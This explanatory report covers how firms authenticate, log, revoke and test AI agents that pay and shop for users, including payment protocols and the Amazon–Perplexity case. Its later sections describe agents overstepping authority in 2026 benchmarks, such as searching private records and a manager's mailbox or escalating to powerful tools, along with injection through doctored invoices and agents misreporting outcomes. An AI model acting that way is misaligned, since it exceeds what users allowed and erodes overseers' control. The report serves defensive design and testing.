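The draft makes the last three rows optional. Most automated traffic only reads pages, and a program that had to add a fingerprint would need to hold all the content it was sending until it had calculated one. The protection in the first row may be enough for reading a public price list, but a change of contact details should have all four.

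### FIDO's work on agents and their users

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's operator, but the portal may also need to verify which user the agent serves. The FIDO Alliance's credentials for agents, still at an early stage, are meant to link an agent to its user. When Dana signs in with a passkey, her device unlocks a private key and signs a fresh challenge from the site, which proves that her device took part. If the assistant could use her passkey at any time, the site would treat the assistant as Dana.

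According to NIST, these credentials would be authenticators, meaning devices or software that hold a sign-in key. With its own authenticator, the assistant could sign in as Dana's agent, and she could cancel its access without changing her own login. A firm can't plan around this yet. NIST adds that the secure method must also be easy for consumers, or they will keep giving agents their passwords.

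### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

A merchant needs evidence that the user wants the purchase as well as evidence of who is visiting. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, which are signed statements of what the user, the merchant or both have agreed. In the version that Google published in September 2025, a purchase would go as follows:

1. Dana asks the assistant to buy a label printer for no more than £200 by Friday. Her device shows her these terms and she signs them. This is the intent mandate.
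2. The assistant finds a suitable printer and asks the shop for a price. The shop returns a basket that lists the printer, the delivery address and a total of £184, and signs it to confirm that it will supply the goods on those terms.
3. If Dana is available, she checks the basket and signs it too, which makes it a cart mandate. If she isn't, the shop can rely on the intent mandate or insist that she confirm the purchase.
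4. A credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies a payment token, so the assistant doesn't need the card number. A payment mandate tells the card network and Dana's bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.
5. The bank authorises the payment. The shop's payment processor collects the £184, and the shop sends the assistant a receipt.

If the wrong printer arrives, the firm can compare the receipt with what Dana and the shop signed. A basket for a £240 printer would violate the intent mandate, and the shop could see this before taking payment.

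The intent mandate gives weaker protection against a bad choice within its limits. A misleading product page could steer the assistant to a poor printer for £199, which Dana's signed terms would allow. If she had to sign the basket herself, she would have a chance to notice. The shop's signature proves only that this shop made the offer. A fraudulent shop can sign its own basket, so the firm should restrict the assistant to sellers the firm already knows.

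### Visa's protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, adapts the signatures used in Web Bot Auth to shopping. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a merchant, and the merchant checks the signature against a key from Visa's directory. The agent can indicate whether it is browsing or paying and include information that helps the merchant recognise the customer.

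OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. The user shops inside an AI service such as ChatGPT, which sends the order to the merchant's checkout system. The AI service authenticates itself with a credential from the merchant. The merchant receives the user's payment as a token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set expiry time.

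| Protocol | Who is authenticated | To whom | Evidence that the user agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of the operator's published key | The website | None |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved | The merchant | Information that the agent supplies about the customer and the payment |
| ACP | The AI service | The merchant | The AI service's order and a limited payment token |
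| AP2 | The user and the merchant, through their signatures | Each other, and the companies that handle the payment | The user's signature on the terms or the basket |

AP2 provides the strongest evidence of consent, because the merchant can check the user's own signature. With ACP, the merchant trusts that the AI service asked the user properly. This is simpler, and may be good enough when the merchant has a contract with the service and the purchase is small. A shop could also combine protocols, using Visa's to recognise the assistant when it arrives and AP2 to check what Dana agreed to buy.

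### Why a payment instruction must work only once

A copy of a signed payment instruction is as valid as the original. If the shop's processor accepted Dana's £184 instruction twice, the signature would pass both times and the firm would pay £368. An attacker could cause this by copying the message and sending it again.

The usual protection is to give each instruction a unique number *n* and an expiry time. If U is the set of numbers that the payment service has already accepted, the service accepts a new instruction only when

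*n* ∉ U and the current time is before the expiry.

It then adds *n* to U. The check and the addition must be one indivisible step, as with shared spending limits. A legitimate retry should return the result of the first payment.

The expiry time keeps U small. A service that receives 50 instructions a second, each valid for ten minutes, has to store about 50 × 600 = 30,000 numbers. The instruction must also name the service it is for, because a second payment service would have no record of which numbers the first had accepted.

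In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) apply these rules in a design for their company, ChainIT. Before a payment, the system reserves the amount from the available budget and issues a credential for that exact transaction, tied to a fingerprint of the payment details and to the session that requested it. The payment system uses up the credential as it commits the money. A separate session credential lets an agent gather information and propose payments, but the payment system must reject it as authority to pay, so a stolen login would not be enough to move money. The paper describes a vendor's own architecture, so it is better evidence of what such a system should check than of how well this one works.

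### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

These protocols assume that the company behind an agent wants sites to recognise it, but Perplexity didn't want Amazon to recognise Comet's assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to use a browser name that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

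Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, in violation of Amazon's terms of service. Amazon also said the system created security risks, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity answered that users have the right to choose any AI they want, and that Amazon objected to Comet because AI agents don't look at advertising.

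The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers, so the courts had to decide whose permission counts. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon customers' accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent needs the site's permission as well as the customer's.

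The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order within days and heard the case. Stockopedia reports that one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. But the court took a different view and overturned the order on 4 August.

According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reasoned that Perplexity itself had probably not "accessed" Amazon under the CFAA, because customers had used the tool to enter Amazon's site from their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

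This was a narrow victory for Perplexity. The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its own users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied software to ticket brokers. He suggests that an agent's provider might be liable if it does enough to help its users gain access. So the ruling is a poor guide to how courts would treat agents that log in from their provider's own servers.

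Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, so Amazon no longer has an injunction, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. It relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of the amended case but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

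In September, Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, without waiting for a court, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. This protects a password from the model, but Amazon still receives a request that looks like the customer's. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

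### Gatekeepers, tracking and blocked tools

The Amazon dispute suggests why an agent's maker might refuse to sign its requests. A site that bans agents can more easily block one that identifies itself. Critics of agent identification also worry about who will control access to the web and how much sites will learn about users.

Many websites receive their traffic through a few large companies, and Web Bot Auth lets these companies verify signatures on a site's behalf. If they admitted only agents they had approved, a new agent might need their permission to reach much of the web. Meunier and Major try to avoid this by requiring no prior relationship between agent and site. Any operator with a web address can publish a key. But the protocol lets each site decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests, so a site can still block a small operator whose signature is valid.

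A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a public card on which an agent states its identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. The card could help small, unknown operators introduce themselves, but it could become another barrier if sites start to demand it. An operator can also write a false purpose on it. Kirazci works for Amazon and the other two for Cloudflare, so companies that control access to many sites are helping to write the rules. Under Visa's protocol, Visa itself decides which agents to approve. Merchants can reduce Visa's power by accepting agents verified in other ways.

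How much an identifier reveals about a user depends on how many people share it. If a million customers use one company's agent, its key address shows only which agent they chose. If Dana's firm runs one assistant for three people, the same kind of address reveals the firm on every site the assistant visits, even when nobody is logged in. A separate key for each user would make tracking easier still. An operator can avoid this by using one key for all its users and keeping their names out of requests that don't need them. On a site where the user is logged in, her account already identifies her, and the signature reveals only that she is using an agent.

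The agent's maker may learn far more about a user than any single site does. In November 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, and identifiers for their devices, after they had turned off its access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that the court hasn't ruled on these claims. If they are true, removing signatures from requests to websites would not have protected these users.

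Sites could also block tools that people rely on, such as an agent that reads pages and fills in forms for someone who can't use a mouse. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court in the Amazon case to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Goldman warns that if sites can impose such bans by contract, people may face legal trouble for not checking whether they had permission to visit. He accepts that site owners need the power to keep out hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

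A site can often meet its security needs without banning every agent. The supplier's portal could let a signed agent download invoices, limit it to 100 requests an hour and allow only Dana to change bank details. Signatures and limits would not satisfy a shop that objects to agents because they skip its advertising. Dana's firm already has contracts with its suppliers, so a simpler solution is to ask each one to agree in writing that the assistant may use its portal, and under which key address.

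## Keeping records, withdrawing access and testing the controls

Suppose a supplier rings Dana's firm in November to say that its £1,840 never arrived, although the bank sent a payment on 8 October. The firm has to find out who authorised that payment and whether the assistant could make another like it. The answers depend on what its log recorded at the time.

### Two logs of one payment

A poor log might have a single line for the payment: "8 October, 10:10. Dana. Payment of £1,840. Success." An investigator can't tell from this who entered the account number, where it came from or which rule allowed the payment. A useful record would contain these entries:

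| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | Number 7731, first attempt, 10:04 |
| User | Dana, by the permanent ID of her chat account |
| Agent and running copy | Accounts-payable assistant, copy 4,417, configuration *c* |
| Grant | Number 212, version 1: one payment of £1,840 to the account in the register, before midnight |
| Tool and arguments | `prepare_payment`, with the amount, full account number and invoice number |
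| Data sources | Amount from Dana's request, account from version 58 of the supplier's record, invoice number from the mailbox |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 14 of policy version 6 |
| Approval | Dana, with a passkey on her phone at 10:09, and the fingerprint *h* of what she saw |
| Outcome | The bank confirmed the payment at 10:10 |

If the money went to an attacker, the investigator would start with the data sources. An account number from the mailbox would point to the doctored invoice, and the policy entry would show which rule allowed the payment. If the number came from the register, the investigator would next find out who created version 58 of the record.

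The gateway, the bank and the program around the model should write these entries, because the model's explanation and its summary of an approval are only claims. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary can mix an approval with ordinary facts and obscure what the approver agreed to. They also recommend recording the version of the grant, so that later checks can account for a change or withdrawal.

The log should include refusals too. Twenty refused payments to the same unknown account may be the firm's first sign of an attack.

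### Detecting changes to the log

An attacker who controls the assistant may try to remove the evidence. Six cybersecurity agencies warn in joint guidance that a faulty or malicious agent could delete audit trails, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026). The assistant should therefore be able to add entries through a logging service but never edit or delete them.

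The firm can also chain the entries together. If *H* is a hash function, the fingerprint of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*).

Changing entry 500 in the log changes its fingerprint and those of all later entries. An administrator with full control of the log could hide the change by recalculating those fingerprints, so the firm should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. If someone then changed an entry made before the last fingerprint was sent, the log would no longer match the outside party's copy of that fingerprint. Someone could still alter newer entries without being detected this way.

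*VERA* uses a similar method for its log of withdrawn permissions. Each signed checkpoint contains the number of entries, a fingerprint of the history and the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint. A service that has seen one checkpoint can reject a later log that is shorter or has a different history.

Chaining can't reveal a false entry or an event that nobody recorded. The firm should therefore compare its log with the bank's. If the bank lists 212 payments for October and the firm's log has 211, one payment bypassed the log.

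### The privacy cost of full records

The easiest way to support an investigation is to log everything the model read and wrote. The assistant's log would then contain suppliers' bank details, private remarks in emails and any password that reached a prompt. It would also show when Dana works and how long she looks at each approval. Anyone who broke into the log would get all of this.

The firm can keep the entries in the table for as long as it keeps its accounts, and store full prompts separately for perhaps 30 days, with tighter access. The chain should cover fingerprints of the prompts rather than their text, so that the firm can delete old prompts without breaking the chain. However, an investigator three months later may learn that the account number came from an email but not what the hidden text was.

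Replacing sensitive values with hashes gives limited privacy, because someone can guess values and check whether their hashes match. A UK bank account number has eight digits, so someone who knows the sort code has 100 million numbers to try. A computer that tests a million a second would finish in under two minutes. The firm should use a keyed hash and store the key away from the log. It should log only a token's identifier, never a usable token.

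### Withdrawing access in the middle of a task

If the firm discovers that the assistant is misbehaving, it should do the following, with several steps at once if it can:

1. Turn off the assistant's triggers and stop issuing or renewing its tokens.
2. Cancel the tokens it already has. If a service can't check for cancellation, the firm has to wait for them to expire.
3. Tell the other services that the assistant uses.
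4. Stop the agents working for it and cancel the tokens they received through it.
5. Cancel any queued actions at the service that will carry them out.
6. Find the data it copied, and delete the copies or restrict their use.

For the second step, the payment service can check the token with the authorization server each time a request arrives. OAuth's standard for this is called token introspection. The check delays every request, and if the authorization server is down, the payment service must either refuse all requests or accept tokens it can't check.

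The third step can use the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard that defines security messages, such as "session revoked" and "credential changed", which one system sends to others that have subscribed. When the firm withdraws the assistant's access, the firm's identity provider could send a signed message to the bank and the company that hosts the supplier register. This avoids a live check on every request, but each service must subscribe to the messages and act on them. The message must also identify the assistant, because if it identifies only Dana, the bank might log her out and leave the assistant running.

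The last two steps depend on how far the work has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already sent.

| State when the firm withdraws access | What withdrawal prevents | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't sent the payment instruction | The payment | Nothing |
| The bank has prepared the payment, and Dana hasn't approved it | Further instructions | Cancel the payment at the bank |
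| The bank's reply went missing | A retry | Ask the bank about the original request |
| The bank has sent the money | Further payments | Ask the bank to try to recover it |
| The assistant has read a supplier's record | Further reading | Discard the assistant's context and any saved copies |
| An outsider has received the record | Further disclosures | Warn the supplier, because nobody can take the information back |

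When the data are sensitive, limiting what the assistant may send out matters more than withdrawing its access quickly. A disclosure can't be reversed, whereas a wrong payment can sometimes be refunded.

### Exposure with 60-minute and 5-minute tokens

Suppose the firm takes *d* = 5 minutes to detect a problem and then withdraws access at once, and each token lasts *L* minutes. If services don't check for cancellation, a thief who copies a new token can use it for up to *L* minutes. A misled assistant can keep access for longer, up to *d* + *L* minutes, because it can renew its token just before the firm stops it.

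| Situation | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has one copied token, and there is no live check | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| The assistant keeps renewing its token, and there is no live check | Up to 65 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Either case, with a live check on every request | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |

The token's lifetime hardly matters if there is a live check, unless that check fails. Shortening the lifetime to five minutes greatly reduces the delay in withdrawing access when there is no live check. If the firm relies on CAEP messages, the delay also includes the time they take to arrive.

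*VERA* estimates how many operations an agent could still carry out after the firm withdraws its authority. The number is *v*(*L* + *δ*), where *v* is the number of requests the agent makes per minute, *L* is the lifetime of its token in minutes, and *δ* is the number of minutes the withdrawal message takes to arrive. If the message takes one minute, an assistant that makes ten requests a minute could make 610 more with a 60-minute token and 60 more with a five-minute one.

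Even five minutes may be too long, as the theft from Azure Key Vault showed. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that a service should therefore refuse any request outside the caller's assignment, without waiting to find out whether the caller is a criminal. This is right for limits the firm can state in advance, such as "only this customer's files". The firm still needs to withdraw access in cases of harm that no rule anticipated.

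### Withdrawing one link in a chain of agents

Agents often share helpers, which makes the fourth step harder. Suppose the assistant and an audit agent both ask the checking agent to compare payments with the supplier register, and the checking agent uses a verification agent at another company. Dana's firm then withdraws the assistant's right to use the checking agent.

A simple program would stop the checking agent and everything below it, which would also interrupt the audit. *VERA* instead names the link to withdraw and stops only the agents that no longer have any valid path from an authorised starting point:

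| Links withdrawn | Checking agent | Verification agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant to checking agent | Keeps its authority through the audit agent | Keeps its authority |
| Audit agent to checking agent | Keeps its authority through the assistant | Keeps its authority |
| Both | Loses its authority | Loses its authority |

A program can mishandle the case in the last row during an emergency. Withdrawing either link alone stops no agents, so a program that calculates the two effects separately and combines the results would also stop none when the firm withdraws both. It has to remove both links from the graph before searching for the agents that remain connected.

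The paper tested the method on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had received authority from more than one source. In 320 selected withdrawals, the agent still had another valid source of authority. *VERA* kept the agent running in all 320, while the simple cascade stopped it every time. A method that searched only one company's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority extended to another company.

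These workflows were built for the test, so the counts don't show how often firms will have this problem. But the structure of the graph causes the errors, so they will occur wherever agents share helpers. The calculation took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the signed proof took less than half a second.

The firm needs a separate graph for each permission. Otherwise, the checking agent's link to the audit could wrongly preserve its access to Dana's payment. *VERA* also assumes that one valid source of authority is enough, so it doesn't suit an action that needs two approvals. It calculates who should lose authority but relies on another system to deliver that decision. If the verification agent's company never receives the message, its agent keeps acting on authority it should have lost.

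### An acceptance test for the assistant

Before the firm puts the assistant to work, it should try every forbidden action twice, using test copies of the bank and the other services. In the first round, a tester sends the requests with the assistant's credentials, without using the model. In the second, the tester gives the assistant ordinary tasks and doctored material and watches what it does.

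The first round tests the controls directly, so it can reveal harmful actions that remain possible even if the assistant doesn't take them in the second round. Suppose the gateway blocks payments to unknown accounts but the bank accepts them. An assistant that always uses the gateway would pass the second round, but the first would show that anyone with the assistant's credentials could bypass the gateway and pay the attacker.

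| Request | Required result |
|---|---|
| Prepare £1,840 for the account in the register | Accepted |
| Prepare £1,840 for any other account | Refused |
| Prepare £18,400 for the account in the register | Refused |
| Send the same instruction twice | One payment |
| Approve a payment | Refused |
| Read staff records | Refused |
| Use a copied token from another machine | Refused |
| Prepare a payment one minute after withdrawal | Refused |
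| Delete a log entry | Refused |

The tester should confirm each result in the service's own records, because an assistant may report a failure when the action went through. The first row matters as much as the others, because a system that refuses every action is secure but useless. Zhou and Zhang recommend counting blocked attempts, completed violations and wrongly refused actions separately. They also recommend testing with timeouts, simultaneous requests and permission changes, which may never occur in a normal run.

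A firm can test an outside supplier's agent in a similar way. Eurasia Review suggests giving the agent a set of harmless test records, some of which fall outside the agreed assignment. The supplier passes if its agent finishes the authorised work and the service refuses every other request before disclosing anything.

One direct test per rule is often enough, because ordinary code should give the same answer to the same request while its settings and data stay the same. The model may answer differently each time, so the second round needs many trials. Even 100 trials without a failure are weaker evidence than they sound. If *p* is the true failure rate, the probability of no failures in 100 independent trials is

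(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

The chance of passing all 100 trials equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295. An assistant that fails about 3% of the time would pass the test about once in 20 attempts, so at 95% confidence the firm can't rule out a failure rate just below 3%. An attacker who sent that assistant 100 doctored invoices would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

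The trials must also resemble the attacks the firm expects. Running one doctored invoice 100 times provides little evidence about other invoices, and attackers will change their wording until something works. If the bank refuses the payment in the direct test, the firm depends much less on this estimate.

### Benchmarks of unauthorised actions

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents exceed their authority when nothing stops them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues) tests agents on tasks that involve no attacker but offer a tempting shortcut the agent isn't authorised to take. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) uses tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* gives agents three weaker and three more powerful tools, any of which could do the job.

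| Source | Size | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 648 tasks, 13 models | Taking an unauthorised shortcut | 2.9% to 60.5%, by model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 286 tasks, four models in 24 configurations | Taking an action outside the user's instruction | 10.5% to 26.6%, by configuration |
| *When Lower Privileges Suffice* | 544 scenarios, 11 models | Using a powerful tool while an untried weaker one remains | Below 10% for three models, up to 64.9% for the worst |

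In one example from Cao and colleagues, a user asks for a follow-up email. The contact record is enough to write it, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of the tasks and took a shortcut in 57.1% of its runs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest failure rate, 2.9%, largely because it did so little, completing only 26.9% of the tasks.

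The rates are high partly because the researchers normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, so its rates don't represent ordinary use. In a human check of 20 tasks, only 70% had a workable authorised path. Still, the researchers observed at least one successful run without a violation on 86% of the tasks they analysed, so most violations were probably avoidable.

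The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues is closer to ordinary work and tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Raising the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations than malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). A firm that tests its assistant only with doctored invoices would miss many of these failures.

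Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This suggests that approval prompts may help, but asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often in some kinds of task than in others. The benchmark may also undercount violations, because it counts only actions that the researchers listed in advance.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, most of GPT-5.2's failures followed temporary errors. It chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after trying one weaker tool, and in 35 after trying two. The firm should include a broken connection in its acceptance test, even though some of these choices might seem reasonable to a person whose first two tools had failed.

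*OverAct* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a tool as authorised only if the user's literal words require it. It applies this to 720 episodes across eight privacy-sensitive fields. *OverAct* acknowledges that users wouldn't object to every extra call, so its results measure caution more than harm.

Benchmark results differ on whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks took more shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between completion and violations, but they compared only four models, three of which completed about 95% of their tasks. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, two small models had the highest failure rates. A firm therefore can't rely on a model's capability, whether high or low, to keep it within its limits.

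All these rates describe agents that could carry out the forbidden action. Zhang and colleagues, for example, deliberately left it possible in their test environment. If a service refuses the action, a model that attempts it 20% of the time may waste effort and set off alarms, but it won't succeed.

### What government guidance asks for

The six agencies' joint guidance from May 2026 is the broadest. It contains more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. InfoCom reports that it recommends giving each agent a verified cryptographic identity and temporary credentials, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It also calls for "centralized policy decision points for each action", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

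NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency followed in October with ten practices for incidents involving rogue agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the parent body of Australia's cybersecurity centre, has published guidance on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and data. ASD says the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. NIST also proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. These would adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents.

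| Guidance | Main demand | A test Dana's firm could use | Binding on the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Identity, temporary credentials, a decision for each action, human approval | Try to pay without Dana's approval | No |
| NIST, CISA and NSA, October 2026 | Readiness for incidents with rogue agents | Withdraw access during a task and time the last accepted request | No, the practices are voluntary |
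| ASD, September 2026 | Restricted access and oversight in the harness | Try to call a tool without passing through the gateway | No |
| NIST's control overlays | Existing security controls adapted to agents | Test each control the firm selects | No, unless a contract or regulator requires them |

US federal agencies are in a different position, because they must already apply controls from SP 800-53 to their systems.

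The joint guidance is more cautious than the other documents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the version published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that prepares payments using a mailbox that strangers can write to doesn't clearly meet that standard, even if Dana approves every payment. The firm could follow the advice more closely by having the assistant only match invoices with deliveries at first, then adding payments once it passes the acceptance test.

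Little binding law covers agents' authority. Otsuka and colleagues found no US federal law on AI identity and no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the EU's AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

General laws still apply, especially on data protection. Cao and colleagues matched the violations in their benchmark to legal provisions in the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. The violations most often matched the EU's rule that organisations should process only the personal data they need. They caution that a match doesn't establish a breach. Still, an agent that searches a manager's mailbox to write a routine email would be hard to defend under that rule.
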